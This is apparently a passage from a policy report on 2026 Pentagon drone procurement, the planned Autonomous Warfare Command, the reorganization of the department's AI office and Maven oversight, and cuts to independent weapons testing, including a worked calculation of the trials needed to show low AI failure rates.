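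Breaking Defense (2026) found in June that the department had ordered only 20,000 drones. Neros had shipped all 2,400 of its drones, and the other companies had shipped a total of 560. Deliveries grew quickly over the summer. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reported that by August 25, the program's public tracker showed 13,440 drones delivered out of 22,320 ordered.

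Companies had delivered 60% of the recorded orders more than five months after the competition, but the program had wanted all of them within about four and a half months. Only three of the 11 companies had finished delivering, and some of the delivered drones were still awaiting inspection. Officials still described the first purchase as 30,000 drones. The department had by then given Neros a bonus order for 2,000 more, which the tracker may have left out, but adding those would still leave the total far below 30,000.

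| | First Gauntlet | Second Gauntlet |
|---|---|---|
| When and where | February–March 2026, Fort Benning, Georgia | Late summer 2026, Fort Carson, Colorado |
| Entrants | 26 companies | 19 companies with 23 designs |
| Long-distance result | 24% of drones reached 10 km | All 11 designs tested reached 15 km |
| Planned purchase | About 30,000 | About 60,000 |
| Public count of orders and deliveries | 22,320 ordered and 13,440 delivered by August 25 | None apparent |

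Roblin blamed the delays on a shortage of parts. Ukraine and Russia build millions of these drones a year with cheap Chinese parts, but American law generally forbids the US military to use those parts. Other suppliers do not yet make enough motors, batteries, chips and sensors to replace them. Program officials knew this and intended the large orders to persuade manufacturers to expand. Some delay was therefore foreseeable in building a new industry.

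The second Gauntlet produced drones with better range. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reported that operators flew 1,858 sorties and that officials considered the new models cheaper and more capable. The organizers had promised a harder test that would include jamming of satellite navigation and radio links. The range figures do not show how well the drones coped with jamming, which is likely to matter more than range in a war against a well-equipped enemy.

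Perennial Autonomy won the long-range category. In August, the tracker had shown no deliveries from Perennial on the first-round order it took over from another company, Napatree. Perennial has supplied other drones directly to military units, so it can clearly manufacture them, but a high rank does not guarantee prompt delivery.

One of the program's two main targets was to give every squad a one-way attack drone later in 2026. There appears to be no public count of how many squads have one. The other target was to acquire more than 200,000 drones by 2027, according to Harper, or by 2028, according to *Inside Unmanned Systems*.

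The schedule fits the later date better. Even at the planned numbers, the first two rounds account for only about 90,000 drones. A smaller competition for "bomber" drones was due to start in October 2026, the third Gauntlet should follow in early 2027, and the fourth will come about six months after the third ends. If companies again have around five months to deliver, the last drones would arrive in 2028. The department might still order 200,000 by the end of 2027, but it would have to buy more in the remaining rounds than in the first two combined, as it intends to do. A Pentagon account of the program gives a goal of 150,000 drones per phase.

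In November, the department announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 systems to Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, for about $782 million. More than 24,000 of them were counter-drone systems, bought under separate orders, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). Only about 1,300 were one-way attack aircraft, and the department did not describe those as part of the Drone Dominance Program. Central Command had announced its first squadron of such aircraft in December 2025, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026).

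### One manager for most drones

During the competitions, Hegseth changed who controlled drone purchases. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which worked on mass-producing cheap drones, had replaced an earlier effort called Replicator, but the services still ran most of their own programs. On June 29, 2026, Hegseth placed the group and nearly all of those programs under a new official, the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems, who reports to Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg.

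The manager is responsible for small and medium-sized drones, uncrewed boats, ground robots and counter-drone systems, along with the AI and swarming software that guides them. The manager also shares responsibility for underwater vehicles with the manager for submarines. The services keep the most expensive programs, which follow a separate approval process set by law. These include the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a large drone that flies alongside fighter jets.

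*Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (Scanlon, 2026) describes the manager's unusual powers. The manager decides whether a program may advance through development, can act as the top buying official on its contracts, and can have the Pentagon's comptroller move money between the services' programs. The manager can also stop any system from reaching the field. Only Hegseth and Feinberg outrank the manager on drone purchases.

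Hegseth has created several managers of this kind in his wider overhaul of weapons buying. For autonomous systems, one person can now choose between competing Army and Navy drones, or fund the same swarming software for both. Previously, such a choice could require long negotiations between the services. The Pentagon's latest budget request included $53.6 billion for autonomous platforms, almost 50 times the cost of the Drone Dominance Program.

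A single manager can also become a bottleneck, since every part of the department must now clear its drone plans with the office before discussing them with lawmakers. The arrangement could also undercut Hegseth's decision to let field commanders buy small drones themselves, because the office can now block their choices or take the money for those purchases. The two policies can work together if the manager handles large orders and shared software while commanders buy small batches to try. Hegseth's June order did not explain how responsibilities would be divided or what would happen to programs already under way in the services.

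The manager is also supposed to both deliver systems quickly and decide whether they are ready to advance. Independent testers could check those decisions, but Hegseth had made deep cuts to their office the year before.

Hegseth did not name a manager when he created the post. By November, Owen West held both that post and a larger assignment. West is a Marine veteran and former Goldman Sachs energy trader who had been running the Defense Innovation Unit.

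### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced that assignment on September 30, 2026, in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. He wanted a new four-star command for autonomous warfare, AutoWarCom, by October 1, 2027. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). Hegseth argued that the Pentagon's purchasing system could no longer keep up with changes in warfare (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*).

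The services normally recruit, train and equip troops, and combatant commands use those troops in operations. Hegseth wants AutoWarCom to have "service-like authorities" so that it can do some of both. A unit that found its drones failing against a new jammer could work directly with engineers on a replacement, without going through its service's purchasing offices. Hegseth called this "warfighting acquisition" and said Ukraine had shown that the ability to adapt matters more than any one type of drone.

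A temporary team, Project Agincourt, has a year to prepare the Autonomous Warfare Command. West, who took leave from the Defense Innovation Unit, leads the team with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. Both report directly to Hegseth. Each service will set up its own component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). The services are also creating career paths for specialists in autonomous weapons, who might otherwise have to leave the field to be promoted.

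Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command that needed legislation, though the headline of Vincent (2026), *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, suggests that the command already exists. Two months later, Vincent obtained the team's one-page schedule and described it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. West and Strasiser issued the schedule on November 30 and wrote that the command's mission had official approval.

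| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| December 4, 2026 | Send implementation guidance to the military and instructions on robotics careers to the services |
| December 31, 2026 | Confer with Congress on the command's proposed powers |
| January 7, 2027 | Send Trump the Pentagon's choice of commander |
| October 1, 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

The first deadline was December 4, and by the next day no one had publicly confirmed that the team had met it. The October 2027 target is for "initial operational capability," which means the command can begin some of its work but is not yet complete.

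Congress still has to make the most important decisions. Vincent reports that it must authorize a new unified combatant command by law, and the Pentagon also wants lawmakers to give the command special purchasing authority and some powers like those of a military service. Congress would have to fund the command, and the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander. The services could lose control of people and budgets to the new command, so their supporters in Congress may resist parts of the plan.

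West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not pass the legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." That could keep much of the work going, since West already has broad control over drone purchases under an order that Hegseth signed alone. But Hegseth could not give the new organization authority that the law reserves for the services, and his successor could take back whatever he had delegated.

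## The reorganization of the Pentagon's AI and innovation offices

In January 2025 the head of the Pentagon's central AI office reported directly to the deputy secretary, the department's second-ranking official. By December 2026 the office had a new name and reported to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael had also gained control of several other offices that bring new technology into the military.

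| Body | January 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Central AI office | Reported to the deputy secretary | Reports to Michael |
| Defense Innovation Unit | Reported to the defense secretary, as the law requires | Keeps that line, but Michael oversees its strategy and budget |
| Strategic Capabilities Office | Director had separate standing as a senior adviser | Keeps a legal tie to the deputy secretary, but Michael oversees its strategy and budget |
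| DARPA and the Test Resource Management Center | Reported to the under secretary | No change |
| Coordinating groups | Defense Innovation Steering Group, Defense Innovation Working Group and CTO Council | CTO Action Group, which Michael chairs |
| Outside advisers | Defense Innovation Board and Defense Science Board | One merged board, which reports to Michael |
| Maven Smart System | Three organizations shared responsibility | AI office leads; the Pentagon will not confirm the program director |

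### Five leaders in a year

The AI office lost many of its senior people before the Pentagon moved it. Radha Plumb, its second permanent chief, left in January 2025, and her deputy, Margaret Palmieri, filled in during the change of administration. Douglas Matty, a retired Army officer who had run the Army's AI task force, took over in April. A month later, DefenseScoop's *CDAO's future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* listed recent departures, including the heads of mission analytics, acquisition and command-and-control work, and the leader of a series of exercises that tested data sharing between commands. The director of the Defense Digital Service, the office's in-house team of technologists, had also left, along with her staff. One official called the office "clearly in crisis." Palmieri later announced that she was leaving too.

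Some people left through the administration's campaign to shrink the federal workforce, and others chose to go. The Pentagon approved about 22,000 employees for the first round of a program that paid people to resign, but the AI office would not say how many of its staff took such offers. The office also closed its chief technology officer's directorate, which had received more than $340 million in fiscal 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of 'efficiencies'*. An official said the effect was minimal because every other directorate had its own technical staff, but declined to say where the people and money had gone.

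Michael explained the departures differently. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort* (2025), he said good engineers had left because the office "wasn't moving to capability," meaning its projects were not becoming tools that troops could use. By his own account, he was not in the building until May 20, 2025, after many of them had left. Both explanations could be true. He told DefenseScoop that he was on a "recruiting binge" to restaff the office, but admitted that it was hard to compete with what private companies pay AI specialists.

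 to restaff the office, and admitted that it was hard to compete with what private companies pay AI specialists.

Matty left in December 2025, after eight months, to work on Golden Dome, a planned U.S. missile defense system. His deputy, Andrew Mapes, ran the office until Hegseth introduced Cameron Stanley as its chief in January 2026. Stanley had led Project Maven and came from Amazon Web Services, according to CDAO's *Leadership*. He was the fifth person to lead the office in about twelve months, counting the two acting chiefs.

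### The August 2025 move

Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg gave the under secretary "authority, direction, and control" of the AI office on August 14, 2025. This partly reversed a decision by his predecessor, Kathleen Hicks, who had the office report to her so that it would have more power. Its main forerunner, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, had started in 2018 under the chief information officer. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls Feinberg's change "an effective demotion."

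The office's rank matters because its work cuts across the department. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'* (2025) explains that the office has powers over policy, research and purchasing, which the Pentagon normally divides among three under secretaries. For example, the AI chief might want personnel records to train a model that predicts staff shortages, and the under secretary for personnel might refuse. Under Hicks's arrangement, the AI chief could take the dispute to the deputy secretary, who outranked them both. After the move, the AI chief first had to persuade Michael to take it up.

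Feinberg wanted research, engineering and operational use of AI under one official, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon's AI enterprise*. He also wanted to settle who would maintain and pay for the department's largest data platforms. He gave Michael 60 days, until October 13, to deliver an AI strategy. Hegseth did not sign one until January 9, 2026, though Michael may have given Feinberg a draft on time.

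### The January 2026 memorandum on innovation offices

On the day he signed the AI strategy, Hegseth reorganized the offices that develop or buy new technology. In the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026), he complained that several organizations were pursuing the same mission and that companies faced "a maze of competing front doors." He made Michael the only chief technology officer, with power to set technical direction for the whole department.

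Michael now leads six offices, including the AI office, DARPA and the Defense Innovation Unit. The Strategic Capabilities Office finds new uses for existing weapons, such as adapting an air-defense missile to hit ships. The Test Resource Management Center looks after test facilities and testing technology, and the Office of Strategic Capital steers private investment toward technologies the military needs.

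Hegseth ordered Michael to prepare the paperwork to make the Defense Innovation Unit and the Strategic Capabilities Office "field activities," a legal category for organizations that serve the whole department. Hegseth said this would preserve their small, fast way of working. He first had to certify the change to Congress, and it is unclear whether he has.

The Defense Innovation Unit kept more independence than the AI office because Congress had protected it. The unit once reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, which senior officials reportedly said "impeded its influence." In the 2024 NDAA, Congress required its director to report to the defense secretary "without intervening authority." Hegseth acknowledged this law but had Michael supervise the unit's planning and budget. The director can still go directly to Hegseth, but Michael's role in the budget gives the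 director good reason to avoid conflict with him.

On January 6, 2025, two weeks before Trump took office, the director of the Strategic Capabilities Office became a principal staff assistant, a rank for officials who advise the secretary directly. Hegseth withdrew the rank a year later, but the office kept the ties to the deputy secretary provided by law.

Owen West became director of the Defense Innovation Unit in January, according to the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*. He later took leave to plan the Autonomous Warfare Command.

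Hegseth abolished three coordinating groups and replaced them with the CTO Action Group. Michael chairs it, sets its agenda and makes the decisions, and the other members assist him. The military services take part in quarterly reviews and in discussions that affect their budgets. This arrangement should be faster than a committee that needs everyone's agreement, but a service that thinks Michael is wrong has to appeal to the deputy secretary or Hegseth.

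Companies are supposed to have two ways to approach the Pentagon. A company with a finished product, such as a jam-resistant radio, would go to the Defense Innovation Unit. When the military has a problem but no product in mind, the Mission Engineering and Integration Activity would describe the problem to industry and ask for ideas. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, credited Hegseth with clarifying who has authority but warned that gaps in the reforms could discourage investment and weaken the defense industry.

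The services had until April 9 to brief Michael on how they would reorganize their laboratories and software teams. Michael had until July 8 to review whether each of his six offices was giving the military an advantage. Hegseth did not require anyone to publish the results.

The Pentagon also merged its two main boards of outside technical advisers. On January 29, 2026, it announced that the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board, which had proposed the department's ethical principles for AI, would become the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board. One of the new board's two subcommittees will study strategic options, and the other will study how the military can adopt new technology and commercial practices. In February the board was still waiting for its formal charter.

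The merger could spare officials overlapping advice. But the new board reports to Michael and would judge the work of his own offices. Neither subcommittee's description mentions AI ethics, the subject of the old board's most influential work on AI.

### The Super Intelligence Office

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence," according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Agencies had to use the new term in official correspondence, websites, reports and job titles. Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. That deadline passed on November 28, and no definition appears to be public.

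The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office on November 13. Stanley said in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) that the department had "moved beyond experimental prototypes." Its programs, contract competitions and partnerships were to continue as before.

Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, and the office's new name does not mean it has one. Vincent noted that Trump's order also did not change any statute on AI.

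After its redesign, the office's website named fewer leaders. An earlier version named the directors of Maven and the War Data Platform, the department's new data-sharing system, along with deputies for combat, intelligence, office work and policy. The office's organization chart from February 2025 also showed a Responsible AI unit. By late November 2026, the leadership page listed only Stanley and Mapes. An anonymous source told Vincent that several other senior posts were vacant.

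### Who runs Maven?

The Maven Smart System is probably the office's most consequential program. The software, made by Palantir, combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other data on a shared map. In a public demonstration in March 2026, Stanley showed how an operator could designate an object on the map as a target, compare ways to attack it and proceed to carry out the attack, all in one system.

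Every combatant command uses Maven, and it helped the military strike thousands of targets in quick succession early in the war with Iran, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). Officials are adding data on supplies, troop readiness and budgets. By September, more than 100,000 people were using the system (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

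Maven's management had not kept up with its growth. From about 2022, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite imagery, shared responsibility for Maven's parts with the AI office and the staff of the under secretary for intelligence. If the software kept mistaking buses for missile launchers, a commander might have had to work out which of the three could fix the problem.

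On March 9, 2026, Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by September 30. A program of record has its own budget line and a place in the department's five-year spending plan, so it is much harder to cancel than an experiment. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), Feinberg promised "clear lines of accountability for performance, oversight, and management." NGA was to hand over operation of the system to the AI office and responsibility for the system's security approval to Michael's directorate. Maven's contracts would move to an existing Army agreement with Palantir.

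The Pentagon signed a five-year contract worth up to $480 million in 2024 and raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion in May 2025. In its fiscal 2027 budget documents, it requested more than $1.5 billion to expand access, which exceeds the limit for the entire contract through 2029.

In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026), Emelia Probasco, a Georgetown University researcher and former Navy officer, said that making Maven permanent would push the services to organize training and maintenance. But she thought Maven had succeeded partly because it had so little structure, and worried that a formal program could stifle innovation. A former senior defense official feared that the military could become tied to Palantir for a decade if it made Maven its main command system.

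Feinberg did not decide where Maven would be housed permanently. He asked Michael to consider a new office for CJADC2, the Pentagon's long-running effort to connect sensors, weapons and commanders across all the services, and Maven might eventually move there. AIAA's conference biography *Col. Molly Solsbury* lists Solsbury, an Army colonel, as director of an office for that effort. By early August she was Maven's program director inside the AI office. Eight weeks before Feinberg's deadline, an official told DefenseScoop that the department was still evaluating its "programmatic options" (*Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, 2026).

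It is unclear whether officials completed the transition by September 30. In November, Vincent's anonymous source said Solsbury no longer ran Maven. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm her role or say who had the job. Savan Kong, the department's former chief experience officer, said it matters who runs a program like Maven.

Accountability for Maven has formally improved, because Michael is now responsible for a system that three organizations used to share. But he oversees six offices and is unlikely to manage its daily problems. Commanders are responsible for the strikes they approve but cannot repair the software. If an update made it misidentify targets, someone would need to decide quickly whether to withdraw it from every command.

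The Pentagon's silence does not prove that the post is empty, because it may have told Congress and the commands who is in charge. Officials earlier cited operational security when they declined to discuss Maven, but that would be a weak reason to withhold the director's name, since the office had published Solsbury's biography with her title.

Michael's directorate also decides whether Maven is secure enough to operate, while one of his offices runs the system and tries to expand its use. NGA had likewise approved the system's security and handled some of its administration, but it was not responsible for getting the whole military to adopt AI.

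### One technology chief or a direct line to the deputy

Several former officials expected Feinberg's move of the AI office to hurt AI adoption. Jack Shanahan, who had led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Breaking Defense that the message to the force was "loud and clear: This isn't a priority." In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) argued that the military needed to spread tools that already worked, and that putting them under a research office would mean treating them like science experiments. They added that new AI tools and policies would have to go through the slow, ordinary budget process. As an example, they cited an early version of CJADC2, which the AI office had developed directly with troops in 18 months and deployed worldwide six months later.

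Shanahan and Plumb had a stake in the standing of offices they had led, but they also knew how those offices got things done. Their prediction of slower adoption looks wrong so far. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil four months after the move, Maven has spread to every combatant command, and Hegseth clearly considers AI a priority.

The move may not have caused this growth. Maven was already expanding when the Pentagon raised its contract limit in May 2025, and Hegseth's support would have helped the AI office regardless of its place in the department. The office also kept more contact with the deputy secretary than its new position suggests. Leaders of the seven pace-setting projects report to him every month, and the office had to update him every 45 days on the overhaul of the Advana data platform, according to Holland & Knight.

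Those reports exist because the current leaders want them. A future under secretary who cared more about hypersonic missiles could neglect AI, and the AI chief would have no guaranteed way to raise the matter with the secretary. Congress could prevent this by giving the AI office the same legal right to report directly to the secretary that the Defense Innovation Unit has, an option the Congressional Research Service raised.

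The move also makes it harder for the AI chief to disagree with Michael. An AI chief who reported to the deputy secretary could warn him that one of the under secretary's projects was unsafe or did not work, but Stanley would now be criticizing his own boss. The outside advisory board also reports to Michael. DOT&E, the independent testing office, remains outside his control but has lost much of its staff.

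Much of the expertise was lost before the August move, so the move cannot explain the loss. Stanley's team includes people from private industry who may know commercial AI better than their predecessors did. Experience with the combatant commands is harder to replace. The Pentagon has not published staffing figures that would show how far recruiting has made up for the losses.

Reduced disclosure is the hardest of these drawbacks to justify, because putting one person in charge of technology did not require it. Michael could run all six offices and still publish the names of the people who manage their main programs, as the AI office did until the autumn of 2026.

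## Cuts to independent weapons testing

In May 2025, Hegseth cut most of the staff of DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office. Seven months later, he told the military to adopt AI faster.

### What operational testing adds

Contractors and government engineers run developmental tests while they are still designing a weapon, to find faults they can fix before production. Operational testing usually comes later, when government testers find out whether the weapon is effective and suitable in realistic conditions, as GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) explains. A drone might fly well for its maker's engineers and then fail an operational test because tired soldiers misread its controls. Live-fire testing measures how well a weapon destroys targets and survives attack.

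The military services' test organizations carry out most operational testing. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) approves the operational test plans for major programs, decides whether the tests were adequate and reports the results to the defense secretary and Congress.

Congress wanted an outside judge because a service that has spent years and billions of dollars on a weapon has strong reasons to approve it. Congress acted after several weapons scandals. In an August 2026 letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, cited the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed tests.

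Weapons still often reach operational testing with unresolved problems. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E had enough evidence to judge the effectiveness of 11 systems and found only four (36%) fully effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. Eleven systems are too few to show that weapons are getting worse.

### The May 2025 order

In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth limited DOT&E to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. He gave officials seven days to send layoff notices and end the contracts that supplied outside staff. DOT&E could ask for contractors again after 60 days, subject to review by the deputy secretary.

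Accounts of the office's earlier size differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them filled. That figure comes from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit of the reorganization, but a table of posts by unit in the same audit adds up to 89. A defense official counted 82 civilians and 12 military staff, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). By any of these counts, Hegseth cut well over half the civilian staff. The office had recovered to 45 civilian posts by January 2026.

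Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. Most of the savings would have to come from contracts and other spending, because cutting 76 filled jobs would save that much only if each job cost nearly $4 million a year. Warren and Norcross wrote that as of May 2026 the Pentagon had not given Congress any analysis to justify the cuts.

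The end of contractor support disrupted work almost immediately. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization, managed the raw test data, and DOT&E's staff lost access to it for about two months. The remaining staff told GAO they had to cover more programs, some in fields they did not know well. They reported gaps in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that small drones face in combat.

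DOT&E also closed its directorate for strategy, policy and emerging technologies, where work on AI would naturally have fit, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office added units for cyber and space.

### Fewer programs under oversight

DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. It had stayed between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. POGO, a watchdog group, reports a drop from 251 to 152, perhaps because it compared lists from different dates.

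DOT&E removed some programs from oversight for reasons other than staff cuts. It dropped the GBU-57 bunker-busting bomb after the weapon worked as intended in the June 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*. Other programs had finished testing, merged or ended. In some cases, DOT&E decided that its oversight was no longer necessary.

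Programs that are never put on the list may be a bigger gap. The services increasingly use the "middle tier of acquisition," a route for prototypes and weapons they want to field quickly. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programs, but by February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of about 110. Its staff told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of these programs.

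### Why AI is hard to test

Unlike ordinary software, whose rules programmers write by hand, an AI model derives its rules from training data, so testers cannot check them one by one. A model trained on photographs of tanks in deserts may have partly learned to recognize sand, and may miss a tank in a forest.

Testers also cannot safely estimate how an AI system will perform in conditions that fall between the ones they tested. If they measure an artillery shell's accuracy at 10 and 20 kilometers, physics helps them estimate it at 15. No comparable theory exists for machine learning, and a slight change in the input can greatly change the output, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*.

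The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), issued a month before Trump took office, sets out DOT&E's approach. Independent testers must keep some test data secret from the developer, who could otherwise tune the model to the test, even unintentionally. The secret data must include conditions unlike those in the training data. Testers then examine the model inside the complete weapon, together with the people who will use it.

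The manual requires monitoring and further testing after a system enters service, because performance can decline after a system passes its initial tests. Retraining a model to recognize a new vehicle may make it worse at recognizing an old one. Accuracy can also fall without any update when the enemy changes its camouflage or the unit moves to a different climate.

The people who use a system also make it harder to test. An operator who has seen a model make 99 correct identifications may stop checking and approve the hundredth even if it is mistaken. Testing the model alone would miss this, so the manual tells testers to check whether users can predict the system's behavior and notice when it goes wrong.

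DOT&E excluded generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by reward) from the manual until test methods for them mature. The manual's detailed procedures therefore do not cover the chatbots on GenAI.mil or the agents built on them. No revised version appears to be public.

### How many trials show a low failure rate?

Suppose the Army wants evidence that a model mistakes an ambulance for a missile launcher less than 1% of the time. Even if the model gets every ambulance right in independent tests, testers need enough trials to make luck an unlikely explanation.

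If the true failure rate were 1%, the model would pass each trial with probability 0.99, and pass *n* trials in a row with probability 0.99^*n*. Testers commonly want that probability to be no more than 5%:

0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

They therefore need 299 trials without a failure. If the model fails once, they need 473 trials in total to reach the same confidence.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures |
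|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The result applies only to the conditions tested. If the Army wanted the same assurance separately for clear weather, fog, snow and darkness, it would need 1,196 trials.

If the developer replaces the model every month and the testers can run 25 realistic trials a month, each version gets only 25 trials. Even if all 25 succeed, they rule out only failure rates above about 11%. A year without a failure would produce 300 successes, but they would be spread across 12 versions, so none of the versions would have been shown to meet the 1% standard. Holding every version to that standard would take 3,588 trials a year.

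Earlier test results are still somewhat useful if the new version closely resembles the old one. Testers can also run thousands of recorded images through each new model automatically, which makes frequent accuracy checks practical. But they still need some live trials, because recordings cannot show how operators will react to the new version. Hegseth's goal of fielding new models within 30 days of release leaves little time for those trials.

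### The case for a smaller office

The Pentagon argued that the cuts would remove "redundancy in the defense acquisition system," according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. The services already employ operational testers, and Michael's directorate oversees developmental testing, so DOT&E can look redundant. Waiting for its approval can also delay a weapon that troops need. DOT&E approved 87 test plans in fiscal 2025 and rejected only one, but it often attached conditions to its approvals, such as testing all of a system's intended capabilities.

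GAO's December 2025 report partly supports the complaint about delay. The Pentagon's largest weapons programs were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, and many followed a slow sequence in which testing came late. GAO wanted the Pentagon to involve testers earlier, test repeatedly, use detailed virtual copies of weapons and keep asking users for feedback. The department's policies reflected these practices better for software than for major weapons or middle-tier programs.

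This is an argument for changing how testers work, and testing earlier and repeatedly may well take more of their time. GAO also found that programs often blame testing for delays when their original plans were unrealistic. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. It had carried out none of them by August 12, 2026, according to Warren and Norcross.

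Hegseth ordered further reductions in test oversight in November 2025. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in a speech. That is a reasonable trade if the acquisition risk is wasted money, but troops bear the risk if a weapon reaches the field with a fault that testers would have found.

Some testing can be made cheaper and faster without giving up independence. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended adapting test safety rules to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, since a failed test of an uncrewed vehicle does not endanger a crew.

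Critics doubted that such a small office could carry out its legal duties. A former Trump official, quoted by Warren and Norcross, said it could not do so with only "a couple of handfuls of people." Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging." The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicted that the Pentagon would eventually waste far more on faulty weapons than the cuts saved.

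GAO's evidence supports the first objection better than the prediction about waste. Its auditors found overloaded staff and missing expertise, but they did not identify a faulty weapon that had reached troops because of the cuts. Such cases could take years to appear. The argument about duplication is weak because a service's own testers cannot replace an evaluator from outside the service. Recent cuts to testing staff across the department may also have left those testers less able to take on extra work, and DOT&E plans to study the effects of those cuts.

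Congress responded in section 904 of the 2026 NDAA, which requires the defense secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job. Appropriators separately asked the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected testing. The office had not done so by May 2026.

### AI test methods and facilities

NSPM-11's deadlines for an AI test range plan and standard testing methods have passed, but neither document appears to be public and no range appears to have opened under the order. The assessment framework that the 2026 NDAA requires is not yet due.

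Testers do have older guidance, including DOT&E's manual, the Pentagon's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) and its guidebook for autonomous systems (September 2025). Guidebooks are generally optional, however. In May 2026, the Pentagon's stated instruction on its web page about developmental testing of AI was to use the guidance until the department approved a formal policy.

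The department has many physical ranges and simulators, but DOT&E considered them inadequate for the newest systems. In its March 2026 annual report, it called for a credible "synthetic range" where testers could run the software and hardware of autonomous systems in simulated combat. It also wanted places to test several uncrewed systems together, and more staff with the software and data skills to measure the risks of AI.

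The annual report has no separate entry for Maven or GenAI.mil, although Maven was already expanding quickly in the year it covers. DOT&E did complete a report for Congress on testing whether AI systems can survive attack.

On July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, making its work harder for outsiders to follow. Members of Congress demanded an explanation, according to Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The Pentagon called the removal a security measure. It feared that adversaries could use AI to exploit the information, according to the Ukrainian news report *Пентагон закрыл доступ к отчетам об испытаниях оружия* (24 Канал, 2026).

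Removing the links does little to protect reports that anyone could have downloaded for years, although AI could help an adversary piece together a weapon's weaknesses from scattered details. As of August 17, the files were still on the Pentagon's website for those who knew the addresses, and POGO had collected copies. The law also requires DOT&E to give Congress a version of each annual report that is unclassified and needs no restrictions on distribution.

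## Contracts with frontier AI developers and the terms of use

The Pentagon buys access to frontier models from a few private companies. Its agreements with them settle questions that the president's memorandums and the department's rules leave open, including whether a developer can forbid a particular military use. Most of the text of these agreements is secret.

### How a frontier model reaches the military

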